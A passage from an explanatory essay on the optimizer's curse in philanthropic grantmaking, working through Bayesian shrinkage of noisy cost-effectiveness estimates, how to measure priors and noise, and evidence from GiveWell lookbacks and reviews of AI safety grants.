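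Confusing the median with the mean can matter a lot. In another comment on GiveWell's post, David Barry supposed that a published estimate of roughly $100 per life saved, for charities treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, matched the top 5% of such charities. If the middle 95% of charities spanned four orders of magnitude, which he took to be GiveWell's view, he calculated an expected cost of $4,500 per life. If they spanned only one, which he took to be the view of Giving What We Can, an organization that encourages giving to effective charities, it was $260. These figures are medians, though, and averaging the lives saved per dollar gives about $315 per life for the wide spread and $220 for the narrow one. Most of the disagreement disappears because a wide spread includes a few charities that save lives for much less than $100 each. The lognormal distribution assumes that such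 charities exist, which may not be true.

A lognormal distribution leaves out harmful programs, and it also leaves out programs with infinite value per dollar. Ord pointed out that some health programs are in this second group because they save more money than they cost.

The estimate for the invented $500,000 grant was 4 times the bar, with noise of 1.1 orders of magnitude. With the same prior, w is only 0.17. The posterior median is 1.3 times the bar and the mean is 2.2, barely above the prior mean of 1.94. The officer's analysis barely changes the funder's expectation, so the decision depends on the prior. If the funder instead expected the median grant of this kind to be worth a tenth of the bar, the posterior mean would be 0.33, below the bar, and the funder should decline the grant.

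More evidence increases the weight on the estimate. If a second analyst independently valued the first grant at 10 times the bar, with the same amount of noise, averaging the two estimates would reduce the noise from 0.5 to 0.35 orders of magnitude and raise the posterior mean from 4.4 to 5.8. The second estimate adds less if both analysts relied on the same guesses, which is why Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis.

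### What kind of estimate is the 10?

The calculation also depends on what "unbiased" means. So far the estimate has been unbiased in its logarithm, so its median equals the true value. An estimate can instead be unbiased in its mean, so that the average of many analysts' estimates would equal the true value. Most of those analysts must then estimate too low, to offset the few very large overestimates. With noise of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the median estimate is about half the true value.

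GiveWell's post uses both meanings of "unbiased". It describes an unbiased estimate as one that seems as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, and later proposes a lognormal error whose mean is 1. If the estimate of 10 is unbiased in the mean, the funder should roughly double it before shrinking it.

A funder's model may well produce neither kind of estimate. Suppose the officer enters a range for each input, simulates thousands of combinations, and reports the average result. If her middle guess is unbiased in the median, this average is 1.94 times that guess, because it includes the upper tail of her uncertainty. The funder should divide the average by 1.94 before shrinking, or it will count that tail twice.

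| What the estimate of 10 is | Figure to shrink | Posterior median | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be too high or too low | 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Right on average across many analysts | 19.4 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| The average of the officer's simulated range | 5.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The answers differ by a factor of almost two, although the prior, noise and reported number are the same. With noise of 1.1 orders of magnitude, the adjustment before shrinking would be a factor of about 25 instead of 1.94, though shrinkage would then remove most of the difference. A funder therefore needs to know whether its analysts report a middle guess or an average.

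### Flat discounts

Many people who distrust a high estimate simply multiply it by something like 10%. Karnofsky objects that such a discount need not reflect how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is, or how far apart they are. Shrinkage depends on all of these. With the prior from the worked example, the two methods compare as follows, in multiples of the funding bar:

| Estimate | Noise (orders of magnitude) | Multiplied by 10% | Posterior mean |
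|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 100 | 5.7 |

The flat discount cuts precise, moderate estimates too much and very high, noisy ones far too little. It divides every estimate by ten, even those already below the prior's center, so it never changes which grant ranks first.

People sometimes discount an estimate for waste but ignore a larger problem, which is that the estimate itself may be wrong. GiveWell quotes a 2010 argument by Will Crouch of Giving What We Can about a charity that spent 74% of its money on deworming programs. Crouch argued that even if the rest of the money did nothing, the cost of an extra year of healthy life would rise only from $3.40 to $4.60, which was still excellent. This allows for waste at the charity but assumes that the $3.40 is correct.

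A flat discount is the right correction for a bias of known size that all the estimates share. It is also right if values add instead of multiplying, the prior mean is zero and all estimates are equally noisy, because shrinkage then multiplies every estimate by the same w. If some grants' estimates are noisier than others, they need different multipliers.

Karnofsky's most extreme example has a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate X whose error has a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1), which falls as X rises above 1. For an estimate of a million, the corrected value is about a millionth. Someone who instead multiplied the estimate by 0.0001, to allow for a 99.99% chance that it is worthless, would get 100. The formula's result depends on the normal prior, which gives almost no probability to a true value even ten standard deviations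 above the mean. A prior that allows for rare, enormous successes can give a very different result.

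## When does the correction change which grant comes first?

If all the grants share one prior and every estimate is equally noisy, m and w in the shrinkage formula are the same for every grant, so a higher V always gives a higher corrected value. This also holds on the log scale, because converting the posterior medians to means multiplies them all by the same factor. Suppose the three highest estimates are 100, 30 and 10 times the funding bar. With the prior from the earlier example (a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude) and noise with the same standard deviation, the corrected values are 13.9, 7.6 and 4.4, which are closer together but in the same order.

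On a long list, the grant with the top estimate may have less than a 50% chance of being the best, but no other grant has a better chance. People sometimes doubt the second point because of the first. In *Given the optimizer’s cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?*, a comment thread on one of titotal's posts, one commenter argues that someone who puts all their effort into the apparent biggest threat has probably neglected the actual biggest one. Another replies that the best-looking option is still the most likely to be the best.

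### When one estimate is noisier

The order can change when the estimates differ in noise, because each then has its own shrinkage weight. Take the grant from the earlier example, with an estimate of 10 times the bar and noise of 0.5. Its posterior median was 3.2 and its posterior mean was 4.4. Now add a rival from the same prior with an estimate of 100 and noise of 1.0:

w = 1 ÷ (1 + (1.0 ÷ 0.5)²) = 0.2

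posterior center = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

posterior median = 10^0.4 = 2.5 times the bar

posterior standard deviation = 1.0 × √0.2 = 0.45

posterior mean = 2.5 × 10^(1.15 × 0.45²) = 4.3 times the bar

The rival looked ten times as good before the correction. After it, the rival has a lower median value than the first grant, 2.5 to 3.2, and almost the same mean, 4.3 to 4.4. The means are closer than the medians because the rival's true value is more uncertain. The rival has a 43% chance of being the better grant, and a 19% chance of being worth less than the bar, compared with 8% for the first grant. A funder that wants the most good in expectation has almost no reason to prefer either.

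The rival would need an estimate of about 117 to tie on the mean and about 316 to tie on the median. A small change in the assumed noise would also put it first. If its noise were 0.8 orders of magnitude instead of 1.0, its posterior mean would be 5.9, enough to win. Those noise levels correspond to typical errors of a factor of 6 and a factor of 10, and few program officers could say which describes their own guesses.

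When two options are this close, more research may be better than funding either one right away. If the funder could learn the rival's true value before choosing, and kept the first grant as a fallback, the expected value of its choice would rise from 4.4 to 6.0. It would be worth spending up to about 27% of the money to get that information. A real study would be worth less because it would only reduce the noise. A commenter in the same thread says of speculative causes in general that the more uncertain and promising an option looks, the more there is to gain by investigating it.

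Shrinkage can favor the noisier of two grants. Suppose both have an estimate of 0.1, well below the prior's center. The posterior mean is 0.44 for a grant with noise of 0.5 and 1.07 for one with noise of 1.0, because more noise gives the funder less reason to believe the low estimate. A funder that approves everything above the bar would decline the first grant and make the second.

### When the grants are of different kinds

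Different priors can also change the order, even if the noise is equal. Suppose a funder compares grants to established research groups, whose median true value is 1 times the bar, with grants to first-time applicants, whose median is 0.1 times the bar. Both priors and the noise have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log10 units. An established group with an estimate of 10 then has a posterior mean of 4.4, while a first-time applicant with an estimate of 20 has a posterior mean of 2.0.

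The newcomer would need an estimate of 100 to tie with the established group. In general, the grant with the lower prior center needs an estimate that is higher by the gap between the centers times (N/P)², with everything in orders of magnitude. Here N and P are equal, so a prior centered ten times lower requires an estimate ten times higher. If the noise on both estimates were 1.0, (N/P)² would be 4, and the newcomer would need an estimate 10,000 times as high as the established group's. When noise is large compared with the spread of true values, the funder's choice of categories can matter more than its analysis of the individual grants.

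The choice of category is a matter of judgment too, because the same newcomer might also fit a category with a much higher median, such as "technical AI safety research".

### When the alternative is well known

Even if the correction keeps a list of speculative grants in order, it can change how those grants compare with one outside the list. Suppose the top proposal has an estimate of 10 and noise of 1.1, as in the program officer's model, so its posterior mean is 2.6. The funder could instead expand a program it has studied closely, with an estimate of 4 and noise of only 0.1. That program's posterior mean is 3.9, so it ranks first. A proposal with noise of 1.1 would need an estimate above 110 to beat it.

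The same applies to the funding bar, since it represents what the money would achieve elsewhere. The estimate a grant needs for its posterior mean to reach the bar depends heavily on the prior. With a prior median of 0.1, the estimate must be about 5 times the bar if the noise is 0.5, and about 2,800 times the bar if the noise is 1.1. With a prior median of 1, these thresholds fall to 0.5 and 0.04 times the bar, so almost any grant of that kind would qualify.

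### titotal's simulation

To see how often unequal noise misleads a funder, titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 options. The true values, in lives saved per million dollars, come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. Fifteen options are grounded (well evidenced), with noise of 50, and fifteen are speculative, with noise of 200.

In each of 10,000 runs, titotal compared the grounded option with the highest estimate and the speculative option with the highest estimate. The speculative option had the higher estimate 93% of the time. A funder that followed the estimates chose the worse of these two options about 70% of the time, and would have saved nearly twice as many lives by always choosing the grounded one.

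titotal then applied the Smith and Winkler correction with a prior mean of 0. The shrinkage weight is 0.8 for grounded options and 0.2 for speculative ones, so a speculative option needs an estimate four times as high to come out level. With the corrected values, the funder picked a grounded option about 90% of the time and made the right choice about 75% of the time.

We can calculate the averages directly from the model's assumptions, in lives per million dollars:

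| What the funder picks | Value it expects | Value it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate of all 30 | 392 | 89 |
| Highest speculative estimate | 388 | 78 |
| Highest grounded estimate | 194 | 155 |
| Highest corrected value | 157 | 157 |

Correcting every estimate saves fewer than two more lives than simply ignoring speculative options. Assessing a larger number of speculative options barely helps either. The funder would have to assess more than 2,000 of them before the one with the highest estimate was worth as much, on average, as the top one of 15 grounded options.

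These results depend on the assumption that grounded and speculative options have the same distribution of true values. Under this assumption, a speculative option is harder to assess but no more likely to be excellent. titotal points out that different distributions would give different results, and that certainty alone doesn't make an option good, since one can be very sure that buying oneself an Xbox saves no lives.

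Most people who favor speculative grants believe that the true values of these grants vary more. If so, the funder should trust high speculative estimates more, because w depends on the ratio of noise to spread. The next table keeps titotal's noise of 200 and widens the spread of true values among the 15 speculative options. To come first, a speculative option must still beat the top grounded option's 155 lives.

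| Standard deviation of speculative true values | Shrinkage weight | Highest speculative estimate, on average | Its true value, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 388 | 78 |
| 150 | 0.36 | 434 | 156 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 491 | 245 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 776 | 621 |

If the speculative spread were only one and a half times as wide, the top options of the two kinds would tie. If it were twice as wide, the top speculative option would be much the better choice, although its estimate would still be double its true value. At four times the spread, both kinds would have a weight of 0.8, so the correction would no longer change the order. The top options would also tie if the spread stayed at 100 and the speculative mean rose from 0 to 78.

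The simulation therefore shows that a higher estimate is not enough to justify a speculative choice, but it can't show that speculative choices are worse. Commenters in the thread disagree about this. One infers from titotal's models that work in a grounded area such as global health can be better than speculative work on existential risk. Another objects that titotal's model of existential threats assumes that very probable threats hardly exist and that nobody updates on evidence. The objection is fair because, under a model that leaves out large true values, large estimates will always look like errors. But anyone who assumes a wider spread of true values for speculative grants needs evidence for it, and high estimates alone are not evidence, since noise would produce them too.

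### When nobody knows which estimates are noisy

In titotal's simulation, the funder knows which options are speculative. If a funder can't tell reliable estimates from unreliable ones, a very high estimate is itself a sign of unreliability. Denrell and Liu (2012) showed in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that when reliability varies enough, the most extreme performers are predictably not the best.

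*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) models people and firms whose results depend partly on merit and partly on how strongly early success feeds on itself, as when a popular song attracts listeners because it is popular. The strength of this feedback varies more between performers than merit does. The very top performers therefore tend to be those for whom feedback most amplified early luck, and the performers just below them have the highest expected merit.

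Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 did worse with their next single than acts that peaked between 22 and 30. The next single of a top-20 act reached, on average, no higher than 40 to 45. Music charts have unusually strong feedback, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere.

The same reversal can happen without any feedback, as long as the noise varies enough. Suppose the true values of a set of grants have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Careful analysts produced half of the estimates, with noise of 0.5, and careless ones produced the other half, with noise of 5. The funder doesn't know who produced which. Bayes' rule gives both the chance that an estimate is a careful one and its corrected value:

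| Estimate | Chance that it is a careful one | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.2 |

The funder should prefer a grant with an estimate of 2 to one with an estimate of 4. Careful analysts almost never arrive at 4, so that estimate almost certainly came from a careless one and is very weak evidence of the grant's value. Beyond 4, the corrected value rises again, but only to 0.4 for an estimate of 10. The reversal disappears if reliability varies less. If the careless analysts' noise were 1 instead of 5, the corrected value would rise steadily with the estimate, and the grant with the highest estimate would again be the best choice.

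When a funder can't tell which estimates are noisier, raising the funding bar can also lower the average value of the grants that pass. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens) shows that when performance is skill plus noise, tougher selection can at first raise the average skill of those who pass and eventually lower it. In the example above, grants with estimates over 1 have an average true value of 0.52. If the funder raises its bar to 3, the average falls to 0.27, because nearly all the grants that still pass have careless estimates.

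A funder can avoid most of this by recording how each estimate was made. If it knows that an estimate of 4 came from a careless analyst and an estimate of 2 from a careful one, it can weight them differently. The corrected values are then 0.15 and 1.6, respectively.

### Dividing the money

The correction can matter even when it doesn't change the order of the grants, because funders usually decide how much to give as well as whom to give it to. In practice, returns diminish, so the funder may do more good by splitting its budget than by giving it all to the grant with the highest corrected value, which would be best if every extra dollar did as much good as the first. A simple assumption is that each doubling of a grant's budget adds a fixed amount of good, proportional to the grant's value. Under that assumption, the funder should divide its money in proportion to the corrected values.

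Suppose a funder splits $10 million between two grants in proportion to their estimated values, which are 100 and 10, both with noise of 0.5. Using the raw estimates, it would give them $9.1 million and $0.9 million. Using the corrected values of 13.9 and 4.4, it would give them $7.6 million and $2.4 million, so the second grant would get more than twice as much as before. If the grant with the estimate of 100 has noise of 1.0 instead, the corrected values are nearly equal, and the funder should give each grant about $5 million.

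Without diminishing returns, every dollar moved away from the grant with the highest corrected value lowers the expected total. The optimizer's curse is therefore not a sufficient reason to spread money widely, though some commenters in the thread treat it as one. Another commenter offers a better reason. Applicants who know that a funder backs only the top estimate have an incentive to inflate their figures, and a funder that spreads its money among several good options is less exposed to the inflation. Shrinkage for noise doesn't correct this bias.

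## How can the prior and the size of the error be measured?

Shrinking an estimate requires three numbers that a funder can't look up: the mean of the prior, its standard deviation P, and the standard deviation of the noise, N. The funder can estimate them from its own work by having several people score the same grants, studying how widely its estimates are spread, or checking how old grants turned out. If that fails, it can use numbers from other people's grants. Each method misses some of the error, and may miss most of it for speculative grants.

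### Scoring the same grant twice

Suppose two program officers value the same proposals without consulting each other, and their errors are independent and equally large. Both are estimating the same true value, so it cancels out when we subtract one officer's estimate from the other's on the log scale. What remains is the difference between two errors, which has a variance of N² + N². Therefore:

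N = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ √2

If the gaps between two officers' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, each officer's error has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The method requires only the evaluators' time.

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) describes an attempt at something close to this with nine real grants. Six researchers who knew the field valued each grant relative to the others. Most did so twice, first by comparing pairs in an app, then by placing the grants in a tree whose reference point was one year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They gave a best guess, discussed their disagreements for an hour, and guessed again. The exercise took roughly 3 to 5 hours of work per grant. Sempere had already run the earlier exercise with inconsistent answers, described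 in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), and expected its six participants to influence several million dollars of grants.

Sempere was surprised that one person's two 90% ranges for the same grant often did not overlap. After the discussion, the six people's ranges mostly overlapped. For one grant, on a scale where the values of all nine grants add up to about 100, the narrowest range ran from 48 to 90 and the widest from 0.1 to 1,000, while another extended below zero. The rough midpoints of the six ranges have a standard deviation of a little under 0.4 orders of magnitude.

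That figure probably understates the noise, because people who have just talked for an hour no longer make independent errors. Sempere says the agreement could come from shared knowledge or from group-think, and suggests having a separate group value the same grants. A funder that wants to measure N should use the scores from before the discussion, even if it bases its decisions on the later ones.

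Disagreement between evaluators can also exaggerate the noise if they are answering different questions. Sempere doesn't remember telling his participants clearly whether to estimate a grant's expected value or the value it turned out to have.

One person's estimate can also change a lot. In an example of an explicit model, Sempere valued GovAI, the Oxford research group that received one of the nine grants. He multiplied a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it would be built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it, and an improvement of 5 percentage points in the odds of it going well. He reported a reduction in existential risk of 0.081%. After replacing the single numbers with ranges, he reported 0.52%, and a little later he used 0.72%.

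Some of this variation appears to come from arithmetic errors. The four inputs multiply to 0.16%, so the first figure seems to include an extra factor of one half. The ranges he lists give an average of about 0.05%, so the second figure seems to have a misplaced decimal point. Two analysts would probably expose such errors if they worked separately, but might not if they shared a spreadsheet. GiveWell's list of its mistakes includes some spreadsheet errors from 2018 that led to extra funding for one of its top charities.

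A funder can also look for inconsistencies between its own models. The Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by their effect on well-being, assessed the Against Malaria Foundation and later Taimaka. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* reports that putting the institute's newer assumptions into its older model substantially raised the malaria charity's estimated cost-effectiveness.

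The main weakness of all these comparisons is that they reveal only the errors that differ between evaluators. Suppose two officers read the same applications, and each application exaggerates or omits different things. Both officers will be wrong in the same direction about the same grant. If each officer's own errors have a standard deviation of 0.48 orders of magnitude, and the errors they share bring the total standard deviation to 1.1, comparing their scores will reveal only the 0.48. Disagreement between evaluators therefore gives a lower bound on the noise.

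A whole field can also share an error. The post *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how its respondents traded off different kinds of AI safety spending. One critic replied that the answers implied respondents were nearly indifferent between improving US government AI policy by 5% and giving a good grantmaker another $8.1 million, which he found extremely implausible. He thought they were massively overrating their own community relative to the government. He admitted to being biased, and he may be wrong, but if he is right, surveying more people from that community would not have revealed the error.

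### Splitting the spread of the estimates

Karnofsky wrote in his 2011 GiveWell post that he pays attention to how much of the variation between estimates probably comes from real differences and how much from error. Statisticians turn this habit into a calculation called empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the same set of estimates that it will correct. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the variances add:

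variance of the estimates = P² + N²

A funder that knows the spread of its estimates, T, and has some figure for the noise can subtract to find the spread of the true values. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.2 orders of magnitude and the noise is 1.0:

P = √(1.2² − 1.0²) = √0.44 = 0.66

w = 0.44 ÷ 1.44 = 0.31

The prior's center is the average of the estimates on the log scale. An estimate 100 times the center then has a posterior median only 4 times the center.

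The method can also be used to choose the number of imaginary average reviews that the beer-rating site counts for each beer. The site uses ten, and Karnofsky noted that it gave no reason for this and that he couldn't see what a reason would look like. He believed the site had once used a higher number, and that lowering it changed the rankings dramatically, with lesser-known beers overtaking mainstream ones. In the shrinkage formula, the right number is the variance of individual reviews of one beer divided by the variance of true quality between beers. Ten is correct if the standard deviation of reviews of one beer is about 3.2 times that of true quality between beers. The site could check this because it has many reviews of each beer, but a funder usually has only one estimate of each grant.

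Subtraction makes the answer very sensitive to the noise figure. In every row of the next table, the estimates have a spread of 1.2, and the last two columns give corrected values for an estimate 100 times the center.

| Assumed noise (orders of magnitude) | Spread of true values | Shrinkage weight | Posterior median | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 13 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 7.5 | 19 |
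| 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The corrected mean falls from 33 to 1 as the typical error goes from a factor of 6 to a factor of 16.

The funder will count any error it doesn't know about as part of the spread of true values. The two officers who share the errors in the applications would measure noise of 0.48. If the estimates' spread is 1.2, they would conclude that the true values have a spread of 1.1 and that w is 0.84. The correct figures are noise of 1.1, a true spread of 0.48 and a w of 0.16. Both sets of figures produce the same spread of estimates, so the funder can't tell from the estimates alone which set is correct.

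A short list adds uncertainty. With 20 proposals, a measured spread of 1.2 is compatible with a real one of about 0.9 to 1.75. Even if the funder knew that the noise was exactly 1.0, w could be anywhere from 0 to 0.67. With 200 proposals, the range would be 0.16 to 0.44.

The list must also include rejected proposals. If the bar is at the center of the estimates and the funder has kept only the figures for grants above it, the spread of the surviving estimates will be about 0.72 instead of 1.2. Because that is less than the noise, the subtraction would give a negative variance. Anyone working from a public database of funded grants has this problem.

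Published estimates may also include a correction already. GiveWell explains in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it adjusts its inputs skeptically, so most already reflect its beliefs after weighing the evidence. A further penalty for uncertainty would overcorrect. GiveWell notes that it could instead remove those adjustments and move the result toward a prior for each type of program. An outsider who applied empirical Bayes to its published figures would shrink them a second time.

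Gelman prefers to estimate the prior and the true values together. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, he recommends a multilevel model to a reader who asked about Airbnb's experiments. Such a model treats the prior's mean and spread as unknowns, so uncertainty about the spread carries over into the corrected values. The model still needs some information about the noise.

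Gelman and his coauthors also considered the parametric bootstrap, which doesn't use a prior. The analyst treats the estimates as true values, adds random noise to them in a simulation, picks the winner again, and records how far its simulated estimate exceeds its original one. The analyst repeats this many times and subtracts the average excess from the real winner's estimate. This correction tends to be too small, because the estimates are more spread out than the true values. With ten equally good options and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the real overstatement averages 1.54, but the bootstrap correction averages about 1.09.

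### Measuring the winners again

A funder can avoid some of these assumptions by measuring the chosen options again with data that weren't used to choose them. Companies that run online experiments can do this with a holdout, a random group of users who get none of the winning features. They measure the total difference between users with the features and the holdout, then compare it with the sum of the gains measured in the separate experiments. The sum will be larger if selection has inflated those gains. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) covers how to estimate this bias in the total effect of a set of features.

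Adding more experiments doesn't remove the bias, just as adding more grants to a portfolio doesn't. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) makes this point about companies that judge a rule for launching features by adding up the gains it would have produced in past experiments. A rule that exploits chance patterns will look good on past data and do poorly afterwards.

*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), published by Amazon, shows that the same mistake can shift money between teams when a company allocates resources by the measured impact of what each team launched. As with grants, a Bayesian estimate solves the problem if the prior is right. The paper also proves that, under the same condition, the 95% interval for the launched features' combined impact contains the true impact 95% of the time. A company running such experiments has a great advantage over a grantmaker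 because it can calculate the noise from the number of users in each experiment.

GiveWell has recently begun to compare its forecasts with later evidence about the same grants. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* covers two grants in Nigeria, and its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a public webinar transcript, adds three more programs.

| Grant | GiveWell's forecast | Later estimate | Ratio |
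|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, cash for childhood vaccinations, $17 million | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | 1.8 |
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A, $7.5 million | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | 0.2 |
| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers, about $65 million | About half of people treat their water | About a third of the forecast number | 0.3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation, bed nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo | Child mortality falls by about 25% | About 25% | About 1 |
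| Results for Development, pneumonia treatment in Tanzania, $13 million | No single figure | About as cost-effective as forecast | About 1 |

New Incentives did better mainly because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of the expected $40. The vitamin A grant did worse because new data showed that fewer Nigerian children lacked the vitamin, and more of them would have received it anyway.

If we count the last two grants as exactly on target, the five ratios have an average of −0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.39 on the base-10 log scale. The typical grant therefore delivered about two thirds of its forecast, and the ratios varied around that level by a factor of about 2.5. A shortfall of this size could easily arise by chance in five grants, so it doesn't establish that forecasts are too high on average. The spread is more informative, because two of the five forecasts were wrong by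 a factor of three or more even though these programs are among the best-evidenced in philanthropy.

The real noise is probably larger, because a lookback reuses many of the inputs behind the forecast. Alex Cohen, a GiveWell program director, said that the New Incentives review checked costs, enrollment and research on vaccines, but had no new randomized trial of whether the program lowers mortality. If the older trial's estimate was off, the forecast and the lookback are wrong by the same factor. For the grant in Tanzania, the share of health facilities stocking the right antibiotic rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government wanted that increase anyway. GiveWell's staff compared the antibiotic with medicines outside the grant, whose availability had risen more slowly. They still found it hard to say how much of the increase the grant had caused.

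GiveWell's review of the chlorine program shows how much results can depend on who measures them. The grantee installed about 24,000 dispensers, as planned, and its routine monitoring looked good. But a separate GiveWell-funded study in Kenya found much less chlorine in people's water than the monitoring had, and independent surveys confirmed the gap. Julie Faller, another program director, attributed it to three or four biases in sampling and interpretation that multiplied together. GiveWell's *Lookback* on the grant describes its impact as revised "somewhat downwards", while Faller told the webinar that the program was substantially less cost-effective than expected. GiveWell decided not to renew the funding, according to *Looking Back to Give Better*, its written summary of the webinar. Giving What We Can found a similar discrepancy at Friendship Bench, a psychotherapy charity that the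 Happier Lives Institute recommends. The charity's own monitoring showed much smaller effects than the pooled research.

Reviews contain errors too. GiveWell first published its findings on July 9, 2025, and on July 21 it discovered a mistake that had roughly halved the estimated effect of its funding for New Incentives. Correcting it raised the estimate for the full $120 million from about 27,000 deaths averted to about 45,000.

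GiveWell chose the first two grants to review because enough time had passed, the findings could inform coming decisions, and the grants were large or important. They aren't a random sample, and both had cleared its funding bar. Cohen recalled that New Incentives had hovered around the bar, and that rejecting the grant would have been a mistake. If GiveWell had rejected it, it would never have reviewed it. Reviews can therefore measure how much a funder overstates the value of grants it makes, but not how often it underrates the ones it declines.

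### AI safety grants

Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, said at the webinar that, as far as he knew, it is extremely rare for a funder to compare actual with expected results systematically. Evidence for AI safety is thinner still. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what had become of the grants that the Long-Term Future Fund, a fund for projects that affect humanity's long-run prospects, made in November 2018 and April 2019. The grants include work on AI safety and on building communities of people interested in such problems. He left out five because of a perceived conflict of interest and sorted the other 23:

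| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 17 grants with a known outcome met or beat expectations. Including the six unknown grants, the share would be between 48%, if they all failed, and 74%, if they all succeeded. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing at first, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

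Sempere quickly searched Google and two online forums, mostly without interviewing anyone. At first he took a lack of search results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of those grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also noticed that people who had already been doing what they applied to do seemed to have done much better. A funder could use that pattern to set a separate prior for each group, although 23 grants is a very small sample to split.

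We can't calculate a noise figure from this review because the "expected" success is Sempere's impression from the fund's public reasoning, rather than a number recorded beforehand. The outcomes are also only early steps toward a benefit. For example, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received a $39,000 grant. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which is difficult to measure.

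A funder could do better by recording forecasts of intermediate results and scoring them later. Someone could eventually check FutureSearch's AI forecasts for safety proposals, for example. In the invented $500,000 grant, scoring forecasts would check the officer's estimate of a 2% chance that a company adopts the team's test, where her noise was 0.48 orders of magnitude. It wouldn't check her guess at how much adoption lowers the risk of catastrophe, where her noise was 1.0 orders of magnitude and which accounts for most of the error.

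### Borrowing a prior

A funder without enough data of its own can take the prior from a reference class, meaning a group of comparable projects whose values are better known. Karnofsky pointed out in the GiveWell post that a deworming charity could be compared with the average deworming charity, health charity, charity of any kind, or altruistic expenditure of any kind. He added that nobody has the figures for any of these groups. There is a separate dispute over whether a funder with no data may simply choose a prior.

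Published lists of cost-effectiveness estimates could help in choosing a prior, but the estimates are themselves noisy. The Disease Control Priorities project compared many health programs in poor countries, and *Model Stability in Intervention Assessment*, a response to Karnofsky's argument, examines what range of impacts the literature supports and whether that range rules out extreme ones. In the comments on *On priors*, a post about choosing a prior for comparing causes, a reader objects that the project's figures are very rough, and the post's writer gives this as part of the reason for not using them.

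A list of rough estimates makes the prior too wide, because its spread includes the noise in the estimates. If a funder took the spread of 1.2 from the earlier example as the spread of true values, and then corrected an estimate with noise of 1.0, w would be 0.59 instead of 0.31. The funder has to remove the noise from the spread first, which again requires measuring the noise.

David Barry's calculation, in the comments on Karnofsky's 2011 post, shows how much the assumed spread matters. He started from one published cost of $100 per life saved, which he placed among the best 5% of schistosomiasis charities. If the middle 95% of charities spanned one order of magnitude, he estimated that the middle charity's cost per life saved would be $260. The estimate rose to $670 for two orders, $1,700 for three and $4,500 for four.

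Four days later, Barry wrote that he had missed one of Karnofsky's key points. The $100 was itself an estimate and needed a Bayesian adjustment, which he found more involved than he had expected. One simple way to include it is to suppose that the $100 has noise of 0.5 orders of magnitude and is among the best 5% of estimates, rather than of true costs. All the figures in this table are medians, in dollars per life saved:

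| Middle 95% of charities span | Middle charity, Barry's version | Middle charity, allowing for noise | The charity estimated at $100, after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 260 | 840 | 550 |
| 2 orders | 670 | 1,500 | 380 |
| 3 orders | 1,700 | 3,100 | 290 |
| 4 orders | 4,500 | 7,000 | 230 |

A wider spread in the prior should make a donor less optimistic about a schistosomiasis charity chosen at random, because the $100 estimate is then further from the middle of the prior. But it should make a donor more optimistic about the program that was measured at $100, because a cost that low is then less surprising.

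Karnofsky was unenthusiastic about the exercise, worrying that concentrating on these numbers would draw attention away from questions such as which factors the published estimates had left out. Barry replied that formalizing a disagreement sometimes shows where it lies and roughly how important it is. The noise of 0.5 in the table is an assumption, and the two sides had no agreed figure to replace it. Karnofsky complained in the same thread that Giving What We Can relied heavily on the published estimates but had never published how much error it thought they contained.

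## How does the correction change if a few grants are worth far more than the rest?

Barry's figures change the width of the prior but keep its lognormal shape. The shape also matters, most of all for the highest estimates, which are the ones a funder acts on.

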